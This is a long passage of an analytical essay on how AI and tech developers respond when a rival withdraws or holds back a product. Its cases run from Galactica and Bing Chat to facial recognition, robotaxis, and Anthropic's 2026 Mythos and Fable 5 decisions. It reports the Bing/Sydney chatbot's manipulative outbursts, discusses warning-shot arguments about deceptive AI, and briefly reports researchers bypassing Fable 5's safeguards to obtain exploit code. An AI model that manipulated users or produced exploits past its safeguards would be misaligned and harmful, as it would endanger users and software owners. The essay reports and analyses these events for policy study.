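| February 24 | Meta | Gave Llama to researchers who applied for it |
| March 14 | OpenAI | Released GPT-4 |
| March 14 | Anthropic | Released Claude |
| March 16 | Baidu (China) | Presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot |
| March 21 | Google | Opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

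None of these companies announced a delay because of Bing Chat. That is weaker evidence than it may appear, since they had been preparing the launches for months and a product can be nearly impossible to stop in its last weeks. But an incident would have to overcome that difficulty to change the race, and this one evidently did not come close.

Google's case is the most informative about what did move developers. Google had had a conversational model, LaMDA, since 2021 but kept it from the general public. After ChatGPT became a success, Google abandoned that caution. In a January 2023 layoff notice, it said it was getting ready to share "entirely new experiences" based on its AI. It announced Bard, built on LaMDA, one day before Microsoft presented the new Bing, and said the public would get access in the coming weeks. It roughly kept to that schedule despite the problems with Bing Chat in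 the meantime.

Anthropic had also been holding back, according to Amodei, partly for fear of starting a race. It released its first public model three and a half months after ChatGPT. Both companies waited until a competitor had a popular chatbot, then soon released their own. The winter of 2022–2023 is therefore decent evidence that one company's release can lead rivals to release sooner, but it provides no evidence that one company's withdrawal can lead them to hold off.

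Galactica scores 0 on the response scale. No other developer is known to have changed anything because of it. Meta's application form for Llama doesn't count, because the scale measures what others did.

Bing Chat gets no grade because there was no shutdown for anyone to follow. If the scale is applied to the incident instead, the grade is a possible 2. When Google opened Bard in March, it said that it had capped the number of exchanges in a conversation to keep them helpful and on topic. Microsoft had introduced the same safeguard a month earlier. Google did not say that it had learned from Bing, and its engineers may well have known already that long conversations go wrong. If Bing did not influence Google's decision, the grade is 0.

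### The letter asking for a pause

The strongest public demand for a stop came from outside the companies. In an open letter dated March 22, 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories would not. It described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers.

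"There was no pause," Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) write in their law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. This looks a little like compliance, but he also criticised the pause letter, and OpenAI had only just finished its previous model. In May Google said that it was training Gemini, a model meant to compete with GPT-4. In July Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI.

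According to the game theory, the letter's signatories were right to ask all the developers to stop together, so that none would have to stop first and hope the others followed. But a developer that was willing to stop if the others did still had no reason to think they would, because the letter came with no agreement, inspectors or penalty. The developers may already have feared the danger. At the end of May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies went on training models. The three might have had several reasons for signing, and a skeptic can say that they gave up nothing by doing so. If they meant it, though, they were in the position of a lab that would like to stop but doubts that its rivals will.

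### Whether anyone could have recognised a warning

Two explanations of the weak response have influenced people who worry about AI. Both are about warning shots in general, and only the first discusses Bing Chat.

The first is from Gwern's 2024 essay *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, which argues that people infer that an event was a warning shot rather than observe it. By definition nothing terrible happens in one, so each person has to decide what it meant. One reader of a chat log sees an early form of something dangerous where another sees a minor bug that is easy to fix. Someone who promises to worry about deceptive AI after a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to any particular standard of evidence. Gwern adds that weak models' first attempts to threaten or manipulate people will look clumsy, and often funny, so people will get used to them. Similarly, investigators of industrial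 accidents find a series of earlier faults that staff had learned to live with because none had led to an accident.

Bing Chat fits this pattern closely. Roose and Scott drew different lessons from the same two-hour conversation, though neither disputed the transcript. Roose lost sleep over it and wrote of a feeling that AI had "crossed a threshold". Scott was glad that the conversation was happening in the open. Microsoft's post described the problem as one of tone. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, rejected that description, but he thought the cause was that Microsoft had removed safeguards that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. A rival could agree with him and conclude that only Microsoft was at fault.

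LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics in the same message that announced the Galactica demo was offline, which made it easier to dismiss the withdrawal as a public-relations problem. Because a company gives something up when it withdraws a product, a withdrawal might be harder to explain away than an incident, but Galactica gives little support to this idea.

Still, Gwern goes too far in claiming that there will be no warning shots. OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records because it gave Anthropic something definite to look for. Sydney's declarations of love gave other developers little more than a reason to test long conversations, which Google may have done. Developers can learn a fix from incidents like these. But Gwern expects people to avoid the larger conclusion that companies should stop building such models, and Anthropic's search does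 not contradict that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the second explanation in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect warnings to be unclear, in part because developers have reasons to play them down. They also expect warnings to come from weak systems, since an AI able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. After a disaster caused by a weak system, companies could argue that the solution is a smarter system. Finally, they think a warning helps only people who are ready to use it. When fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause. AI developers cannot do that, Yudkowsky and Soares write, so they retrain a model until the bad behaviour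 becomes rare.

The first two expectations fit Bing Chat well. People disagreed from the first day about what it meant, and it could only produce text. The idea about preparation is harder to test, because whenever a warning achieves nothing, one can say afterwards that people were unprepared. But some evidence supports it. The people behind the March letter demanded a pause and got plenty of public attention, but they had no law or agency through which to bring one about. Italy's data-protection authority already had legal powers, and it used them against ChatGPT on privacy grounds within days of the letter.

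The two explanations differ on whether a real disaster would change minds. Gwern's reasoning covers near misses and leaves open that serious harm would. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, pointing out that research on making viruses more dangerous continued after the COVID pandemic. Neither Galactica nor Bing Chat caused enough harm to settle the question. Tan's model, in which a limited disaster barely changes the race unless it brings new rules, is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

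### The case that the response was about right

Both explanations assume there was something to respond to, but a developer at Google in February 2023 could reasonably have thought otherwise. Roose pointed out that Bing's chatbot could not do any of the things it described. It was available only to testers, and Microsoft's figures suggested that about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. Much of its worst output came after users had asked for it. Mowshowitz, who took the episode seriously, warned against reading much into a system's answers to questions about how it feels. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, in which a performer goes along with whatever scene a partner proposes. Galactica's fabrications were a nuisance and, as Pineau said, would hardly have been news a year later.

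On this view, Microsoft easily fixed a small problem, rivals saw this, and nobody had a reason to withdraw anything. As a judgment on the product, this seems right. Shutting down Bing Chat would have protected very few people from minor harm, and a rival that delayed its own chatbot in response would have gained no more safety than a cap on conversation length could provide.

It is less convincing as a reason for carrying on with the next model. Scott told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had expressed dark desires or declared its love. The cap ended conversations before they reached that stage, so it worked without anyone finding out the cause. Gwern notes that users were still getting Sydney-like behaviour from other companies' models a year and a half later, including a version of Llama that Meta released in 2024. The harm was still slight, but developers had learned that they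 could release a model whose behaviour they could not explain, limit the worst of it, and gain users at the same time.

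## Facial recognition in 2020 and robotaxis in 2023

No other company changed course when Meta withdrew Galactica, but rivals had responded to an earlier withdrawal within days. In June 2020 IBM announced that it had left the general-purpose facial recognition business, and by the end of that week Amazon and Microsoft had both promised not to sell the technology to US police. When the robotaxi company Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, its main rival, Waymo, kept operating and then expanded.

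### Three announcements in four days

Police mostly use facial recognition to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known ones. On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress that the company "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". He also opposed using any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and asked for a national debate on whether police should use facial recognition at all. The blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias* reprints the letter.

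On Wednesday Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its Rekognition software, hoping to give Congress time to pass rules. On Thursday Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar promise at a Washington Post event.

| Company | Date in 2020 | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | June 8 | Offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Systems it did not regard as general-purpose |
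| Amazon | June 10 | Police use of Rekognition, for one year | Use by groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims |
| Microsoft | June 11 | Sales to US police departments until a national law governs the technology | Sales to other customers |

Amazon's promise meant giving up police customers it already served, though Consumer Reports noted that the company did not say it would stop working with federal clients such as the FBI. Microsoft had no police customers to lose, as Smith said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

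### How much of this was IBM's doing

The timing suggests that IBM set off the other two. When Smith announced Microsoft's decision, he also mentioned IBM's and Amazon's and called them important. Amazon gave a different reason in its statement, that Congress appeared ready to regulate. Democrats had introduced the Justice in Policing Act on the same Monday as IBM's letter. The bill would have barred police from using facial recognition on body-camera footage without a warrant.

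All three companies also faced the same protests. Amazon said nothing about Rekognition during the first two weeks of protests, then acted two days after IBM, so IBM's decision probably affected at least the timing. But the protests were still growing, and Amazon might have acted that month anyway.

The evidence against the technology predated Amazon's June 2020 moratorium. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, had tested how well commercial software identified a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's was wrong for almost 35% of darker-skinned women and less than 1% of lighter-skinned men, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, later confirmed the pattern, Consumer Reports wrote. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji had found similar bias in Amazon's software. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of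 Rekognition* credits the moratorium to years of pressure from campaigners and investors. Amazon had resisted that pressure until then, so the audits cannot explain the date, although they gave the protesters a specific demand.

IBM may have decided to leave the facial recognition business before the protests began. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the company had reached its decisions over months, and CNBC reported that the business brought in no significant revenue (The Express Tribune carried both reports).

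Amazon also had little at stake. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, paid a $700 setup charge and about $7 a month for Amazon's system. Officers there ran more than a thousand searches in a year and credited the system with dozens of arrests.

In the two-lab example, a lab that stopped alone lost a lot, but Amazon gave up close to nothing. Amazon could also avoid most of the harm by stopping alone, because the damage to its reputation came from its own sales to police and would end when those sales ended, whatever other vendors did. A lab that fears a catastrophe is in a worse position, because a rival's model could still cause one after the lab has stopped.

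IBM's exit could still have influenced Amazon, because it left Amazon more conspicuous as one of the few household names selling facial recognition to police. Once Amazon had stopped too, Microsoft would have found it awkward not to do the same. This kind of pressure works on companies that the public already knows and that have much larger businesses to protect.

### The vendors that kept selling

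Companies whose main business was facial recognition did not follow. Clearview AI, Ayonix, Cognitec and iOmniscient told CNN (2020) that they would keep selling to police, and several of their executives said their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. The Japanese company NEC also stayed in the market. Clearview had about 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada, and the French company Idemia supplied the New York Police Department.

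Smith had warned about this on the day he made his promise. Vanian (2020) reported in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* that Smith said if all the responsible companies ceded the market "to those who are not prepared to take a stance", the result would not serve the country or its Black citizens. Smith used this to argue for a law. The argument also suited Microsoft, which wanted rules it could sell under. The American Civil Liberties Union urged the company to stop promoting state bills that would, in its view, legitimise police use.

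A Georgetown University researcher told the Wall Street Journal that the three withdrawals did little to reduce what police could buy, because little-known firms already held most police contracts, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. Later that month, the case of Robert Williams became public. Detroit police had arrested him for shoplifting after a false match, perhaps the first known wrongful arrest of its kind. Quartz reported that the software came from DataWorks Plus and used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. None of the three companies that had withdrawn was involved.

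Police still use facial recognition widely. New York's police ran about 26,000 facial recognition analyses in 2025 with products from DataWorks and Idemia, city investigators found (Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*). In March 2026 criminal investigators at the US tax agency, the IRS, bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview, less than two years after the agency told federal auditors that the investigators had no plans to do so (Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal*). Local resistance sometimes delays a purchase. In November 2026 the sheriff of Harris County, Texas, withdrew a proposed $288,000 Clearview contract that needed county commissioners' approval, and did not say whether it would return.

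### What the three companies did next

Within two months of Krishna's letter, IBM signed a £7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that would let police search several databases and look for facial matches using an existing algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. In 2023 it signed another, worth £54.7 million, for a national biometrics platform that would offer facial recognition to police and immigration officials (Liberty Investigates, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*). IBM told reporters that the work was "consistent with our 2020 commitment" (WRAL TechWire (2023)). Campaigners at Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK called it a reversal.

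Whether IBM broke its promise depends on what "general purpose" means. A system built for one government department arguably isn't general-purpose, so IBM may have kept its promise as worded. But most people who praised the company in 2020 probably thought it had stopped helping police identify faces.

Amazon extended its moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, Reuters reported in *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. Almost three years later, the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Amazon's Rekognition, which analyses faces and other things in images and video. Neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to the facial recognition functions, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. By October 2025, Amazon's cloud division was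 also promoting other companies' surveillance products to police, including face tracking from Veritone, Biometric Update reported.

In 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition services. In May 2024, according to Quartz, it barred facial recognition by or for US police departments on its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. Of the companies that made promises about facial recognition, Microsoft gave up the least, and on the public record it has kept its promise best.

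Congress has not passed the federal law that Amazon and Microsoft asked for. The House of Representatives passed the Justice in Policing Act in June 2020 and again in March 2021, but the Senate never did, and talks between the parties collapsed that September. Meanwhile, trade groups had been lobbying against a ban on police use. Quartz found that one of them, the Security Industry Association, represented NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Rank One. So the companies that stayed in the market were paying to keep police use legal after the best-known ones had left.

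Some cities and states did restrict police use. Two weeks after Microsoft's announcement, Boston banned its agencies from using facial recognition. San Francisco had done the same in 2019, before any of the three companies acted, so the local bans were part of a campaign that had already begun.

### After the death in Tempe

Self-driving cars have had two prominent suspensions, both after a car hit a pedestrian. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its tests in Arizona, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state.

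Two other companies took their test cars off public roads. Toyota said it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers. Nvidia, which supplied computing hardware for Uber's cars, said it wanted to learn from the crash. A third company, nuTonomy, paused testing in Boston because the city asked it to.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, both carried on. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said within a week that he was confident his company's technology could have handled the situation. Three days later, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its service.

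Federal investigators later found reasons to blame Uber in particular. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had not designed that system to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Krafcik could not have known all this when he made his claim, and nobody outside Waymo could test the claim.

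Uber resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving unit to a start-up, Aurora, two years later.

### Cruise stops and Waymo expands

By the summer of 2023 Cruise and Waymo were the only two companies running driverless taxis for the public in San Francisco. Local officials had complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines, and protesters had disabled cars from both companies by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Despite this, in August the state's transport regulator allowed both companies to charge for rides at any hour.

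On October 2 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not initially telling officials about the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Lawyers Cruise then hired found that employees had tried to play the video over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other city too, though only California had ordered a stop.

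California had suspended only one company's permits, whereas regulators in 2019 had grounded every Boeing 737 MAX. Waymo's permits remained valid, and its cars stayed on the road. In December 2023 Waymo published a comparison covering about 7 million driverless miles, which showed far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In January it applied to expand into Los Angeles and the suburbs south of San Francisco. The regulator briefly put the application on hold, then approved it on March 1, 2024.

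Waymo's cars had faults too. In December, two of them hit the same towed pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart. Waymo updated the software on its fleet and kept operating.

Cruise lost its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff within two months. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with human safety drivers, but GM stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, and it cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The accident alone does not explain the decision, because Cruise was already losing a lot of money. But Cruise spent the fourteen months before GM's decision rebuilding, while Waymo added cities and riders.

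In November 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US cities (InsideEVs, *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*), up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. Bloomberg's estimates for each city, reproduced in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to at least 3,600 cars. Uber sold its own self-driving unit and now offers Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo plans to end that arrangement in January 2028.

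### Why one stop spread and the other did not

| | Facial recognition, 2020 | Uber, 2018 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping for a rival | Very small | Small for Toyota and Nvidia, large for Waymo and Cruise | Waymo's whole business |
| Who stopped | Three famous companies with few police contracts | Uber and a few others that were testing | One of two companies with driverless taxis in San Francisco |
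| Public pressure | Nationwide protests against police | Brief, mostly on Uber | Local, and after the crash mostly on Cruise |
| Where people put the fault | The technology, and how police used it | Mostly Uber | Mostly Cruise |
| Grade on the response scale | 3, among large companies only | 3, narrow and temporary | 0 |

Facial recognition gets a 3 because Amazon withdrew a comparable product from police. Microsoft's promise alone would hardly rate above a 1, since the company had no sales to stop. Both responses had other causes besides IBM's step, and the specialised vendors would score 0. The local bans don't raise the grade to 5, since they applied only to particular police forces and left developers free to sell elsewhere. The 2018 robotaxi case also gets a 3 because Toyota and Nvidia held back comparable cars, though the two leading companies did not. After Cruise's withdrawal in 2023,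 no other company is known to have taken a car off the road.

The cost of stopping explains these results better than the other factors. Amazon, Toyota and Nvidia all stopped, which they could do without endangering their main businesses, while Clearview and Waymo could not and continued. A frontier developer deciding whether to switch off its best model is closer to Waymo's position than to Amazon's, because its main business is selling access to models. Google and Microsoft have other income, but neither treats AI as a sideline the way Amazon could treat police sales of Rekognition.

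Public pressure clearly helped in 2020, and it may have been necessary, because Amazon had long known about the audits without acting. But it worked only on companies with a public reputation to lose. Waymo also faced pressure in San Francisco, where a crowd in Chinatown set one of its cars on fire in February 2024. By then, however, Waymo could point to Cruise's suspension as evidence that the regulator removed unsafe operators.

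When companies with a larger share of the market withdraw, more people are protected from the product, but rivals also seem to have more to gain by staying. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft held little of the police market for facial recognition, so their withdrawal left few customers for other vendors to gain. When Cruise stopped, Waymo became the only company offering driverless rides in San Francisco.

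Whether people blamed the company or the technology mattered less than it first appears. The audits had found errors in several companies' facial recognition products, and a government agency had confirmed the problem, but specialised vendors went on selling similar software. A shared fault therefore doesn't make a rival stop if stopping would ruin it. Blaming one company does make it easy for its rivals to carry on. Some of Cruise's failure was specific to Cruise, especially what it told regulators, but any robotaxi needs a rule for what to do after a collision, and a rival's software might have had a similar gap.

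Waymo's later record suggests that its confidence was mostly justified. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) found that its crashes in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but that about 80% of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury. By the company's own figures, crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023. The regulator could judge Waymo separately from Cruise because both companies had to report their crashes and had each driven millions of miles. Waymo could also change its software after a crash because its engineers could find out what had gone wrong. Microsoft's engineers could not do this with Bing Chat.

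## Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5, 2026

A frontier developer that holds back its best model gives up far more than Amazon did when it turned away police customers. Anthropic did this twice in 2026. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offered it only to selected partners. In June it switched off Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, three days after launch because the US government ordered it to. Both times OpenAI had a comparable model on sale or nearly ready, so the two cases show how a close rival responds when a lab holds back a model.

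### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

In February 2026, before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems. It had never taken this precaution before. Staff got access on February 24. The model proved able to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), these skills were the main reason for not releasing the model to the public. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

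Defenders can use the same skills to find and repair flaws. On April 7 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders the model first. Its launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gives the price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, with up to $100 million in free credits. The partners were meant to fix as many flaws as they could before attackers got a model this strong.

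Anthropic rated the catastrophic risks of Mythos Preview as low and called it the company's best-aligned model so far, but warned that its rare misbehaviour could be serious because the model was so capable. Anthropic's leaders chose to hold the model back, which the company said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require. Even a rival with the same policy would therefore have been free to release a similar model.

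Staged access also depends on keeping unapproved users out. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is highly critical of Anthropic, notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### OpenAI releases GPT-5.5

OpenAI was close behind. About a week after the Mythos announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported that OpenAI was preparing a large new model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of a new round of pretraining. OpenAI released it within weeks as GPT-5.5. OpenAI had clearly done most of the work before it could have learned of Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back, so that decision could not have affected whether GPT-5.5 existed, though it could have affected how OpenAI released the model.

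The best comparison of the two models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Two other models that AISI tested, and a later version of Mythos Preview, give a sense of how quickly models improved.

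| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, as first tested | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in AISI's first report, 3 of 10 in a later one |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |

AISI reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. So Anthropic probably still had the stronger model in May. But with only ten attempts, chance alone could easily produce a gap between three successes and six. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos on some of AISI's shorter tasks, which test one skill at a time.

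OpenAI's model performed about as well as Mythos Preview on an independent test of the skill that had led Anthropic to hold its model back. These results do not show that either model could break into a well-defended company. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected systems once somebody had given it a way in.

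*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) notes that OpenAI nevertheless put GPT-5.5 on general sale. AISI published its first GPT-5.5 results on April 30, 23 days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Axios concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. OpenAI may have trusted its safeguards, and may have disagreed with Anthropic about the danger. But Anthropic's example did not make OpenAI hold back a comparable model, and this was the clearest opportunity for it to influence a rival.

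### What the hold cost Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that block high-risk requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a small number of trusted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

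In October, Amodei told a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI on X that Anthropic had models of this class in February but waited until June, when stronger safeguards were ready, to release one generally. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially.

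This is Amodei's own estimate, and he made it while defending his record. GPT-5.5 lends it some support, because OpenAI was selling a model with similar hacking skills for several weeks before Anthropic sold one to the public. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Big Technology asked in April whether talk of danger might be hiding a shortage of the computing power needed to serve so large a model to everyone. That question is unresolved, but if Anthropic lacked the computing power, it gave up less than Amodei suggests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions on the list were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make them.

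Critics also asked how a model could be too dangerous in April and fit for sale in June. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Anthropic had simply added some guardrails and "pushed it out the door" (Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*). He saw a repeat of 2019, when OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full. Anthropic replied that the safeguards made the model fit for sale. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, partly by moving staff from other teams.

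Anthropic also defended the release in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that its safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models "already deployed across the industry". This is a reasonable standard for one company, since withholding a model protects few people if they can buy its equivalent elsewhere. But it makes it hard for one company to keep holding back alone, because each time a rival releases a riskier model, the level of risk that a cautious developer can call normal goes up. The company that released its model then influences the one that waited, which is the reverse of what people hope for.

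The hold did not slow Anthropic's development much either, as far as outsiders can tell. Staff kept using Mythos Preview, and its successor was ready two months after the announcement.

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

On June 12, the US government, citing its national security powers, directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not mention American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

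The government's letter did not explain the specific concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. The researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one.

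Anthropic obeyed the government but objected. It said that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. It argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Still, other developers could have checked the claim about their models, and there is no sign that the government restricted GPT-5.5 or that OpenAI withdrew it.

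Anthropic accepted such powers in principle. That same month, Amodei had called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a law letting the government block or reverse the release of a dangerous model after independent testing, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The June directive reversed a release without a public test or a stated standard.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days. Users regained access on July 1. Anthropic had by then:

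- trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases;
- accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and arranged for the older Opus 4.8 to answer blocked requests instead;
- promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

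Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly.

### What rivals did while it was off

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners responded to the episode by beginning to draft a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, which is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. The draft scores four things: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, a government could tell a minor weakness from a serious one before deciding to act. The effort was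 meant to make sudden shutdowns rarer, and companies did not have to stop anything to join it.

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most direct competitor to Fable 5, in late June, while Fable 5 was still off. The timing is weak evidence about whether OpenAI hurried, because a company needs months to prepare such a model, though it can move an announcement by a week or two. Like Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 went first to a small group of partners.

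There is little evidence that OpenAI gained customers, and most of it is Simon Willison's impression in July. Anthropic's customers could also fall back on its Opus 4.8, which probably limited the losses. The clearest sign that customers missed Fable 5 is the executives' letter asking the administration to lift the ban.

If Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, a rival could have learned little about new dangers from the episode. It could have learned that the government could take a product off the market three days after launch, without warning, over a weakness that a competitor's or partner's researchers might find. The sensible response was to involve officials before launch and to be able to tell users apart. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they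 needed controls for checking users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey a similar directive without switching off its model for everybody.

### How staged access spread

Later in the year Anthropic's two largest American rivals each restricted access to a leading model. On September 1 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Other customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 and restricted access to it at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

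Anthropic's example is one possible reason. The arrangement for Astra closely resembles the split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Google had direct experience of the method as a Glasswing partner since April. Big Technology wrote that OpenAI officials were already planning in April to give a separate cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. It also asked whether calling a model the most dangerous had become a way to advertise it as the most powerful. If so, staged access spread partly because it is good marketing, and its spread would be weak evidence that companies would copy a more expensive form of restraint.

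The companies may also have reached the same decision separately. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working independently. Any developer near the frontier would therefore face the problem at about the same time as Anthropic. OpenAI's stated reason for restricting Astra was its own risk rating, so it did not need Anthropic to identify hacking as a concern.

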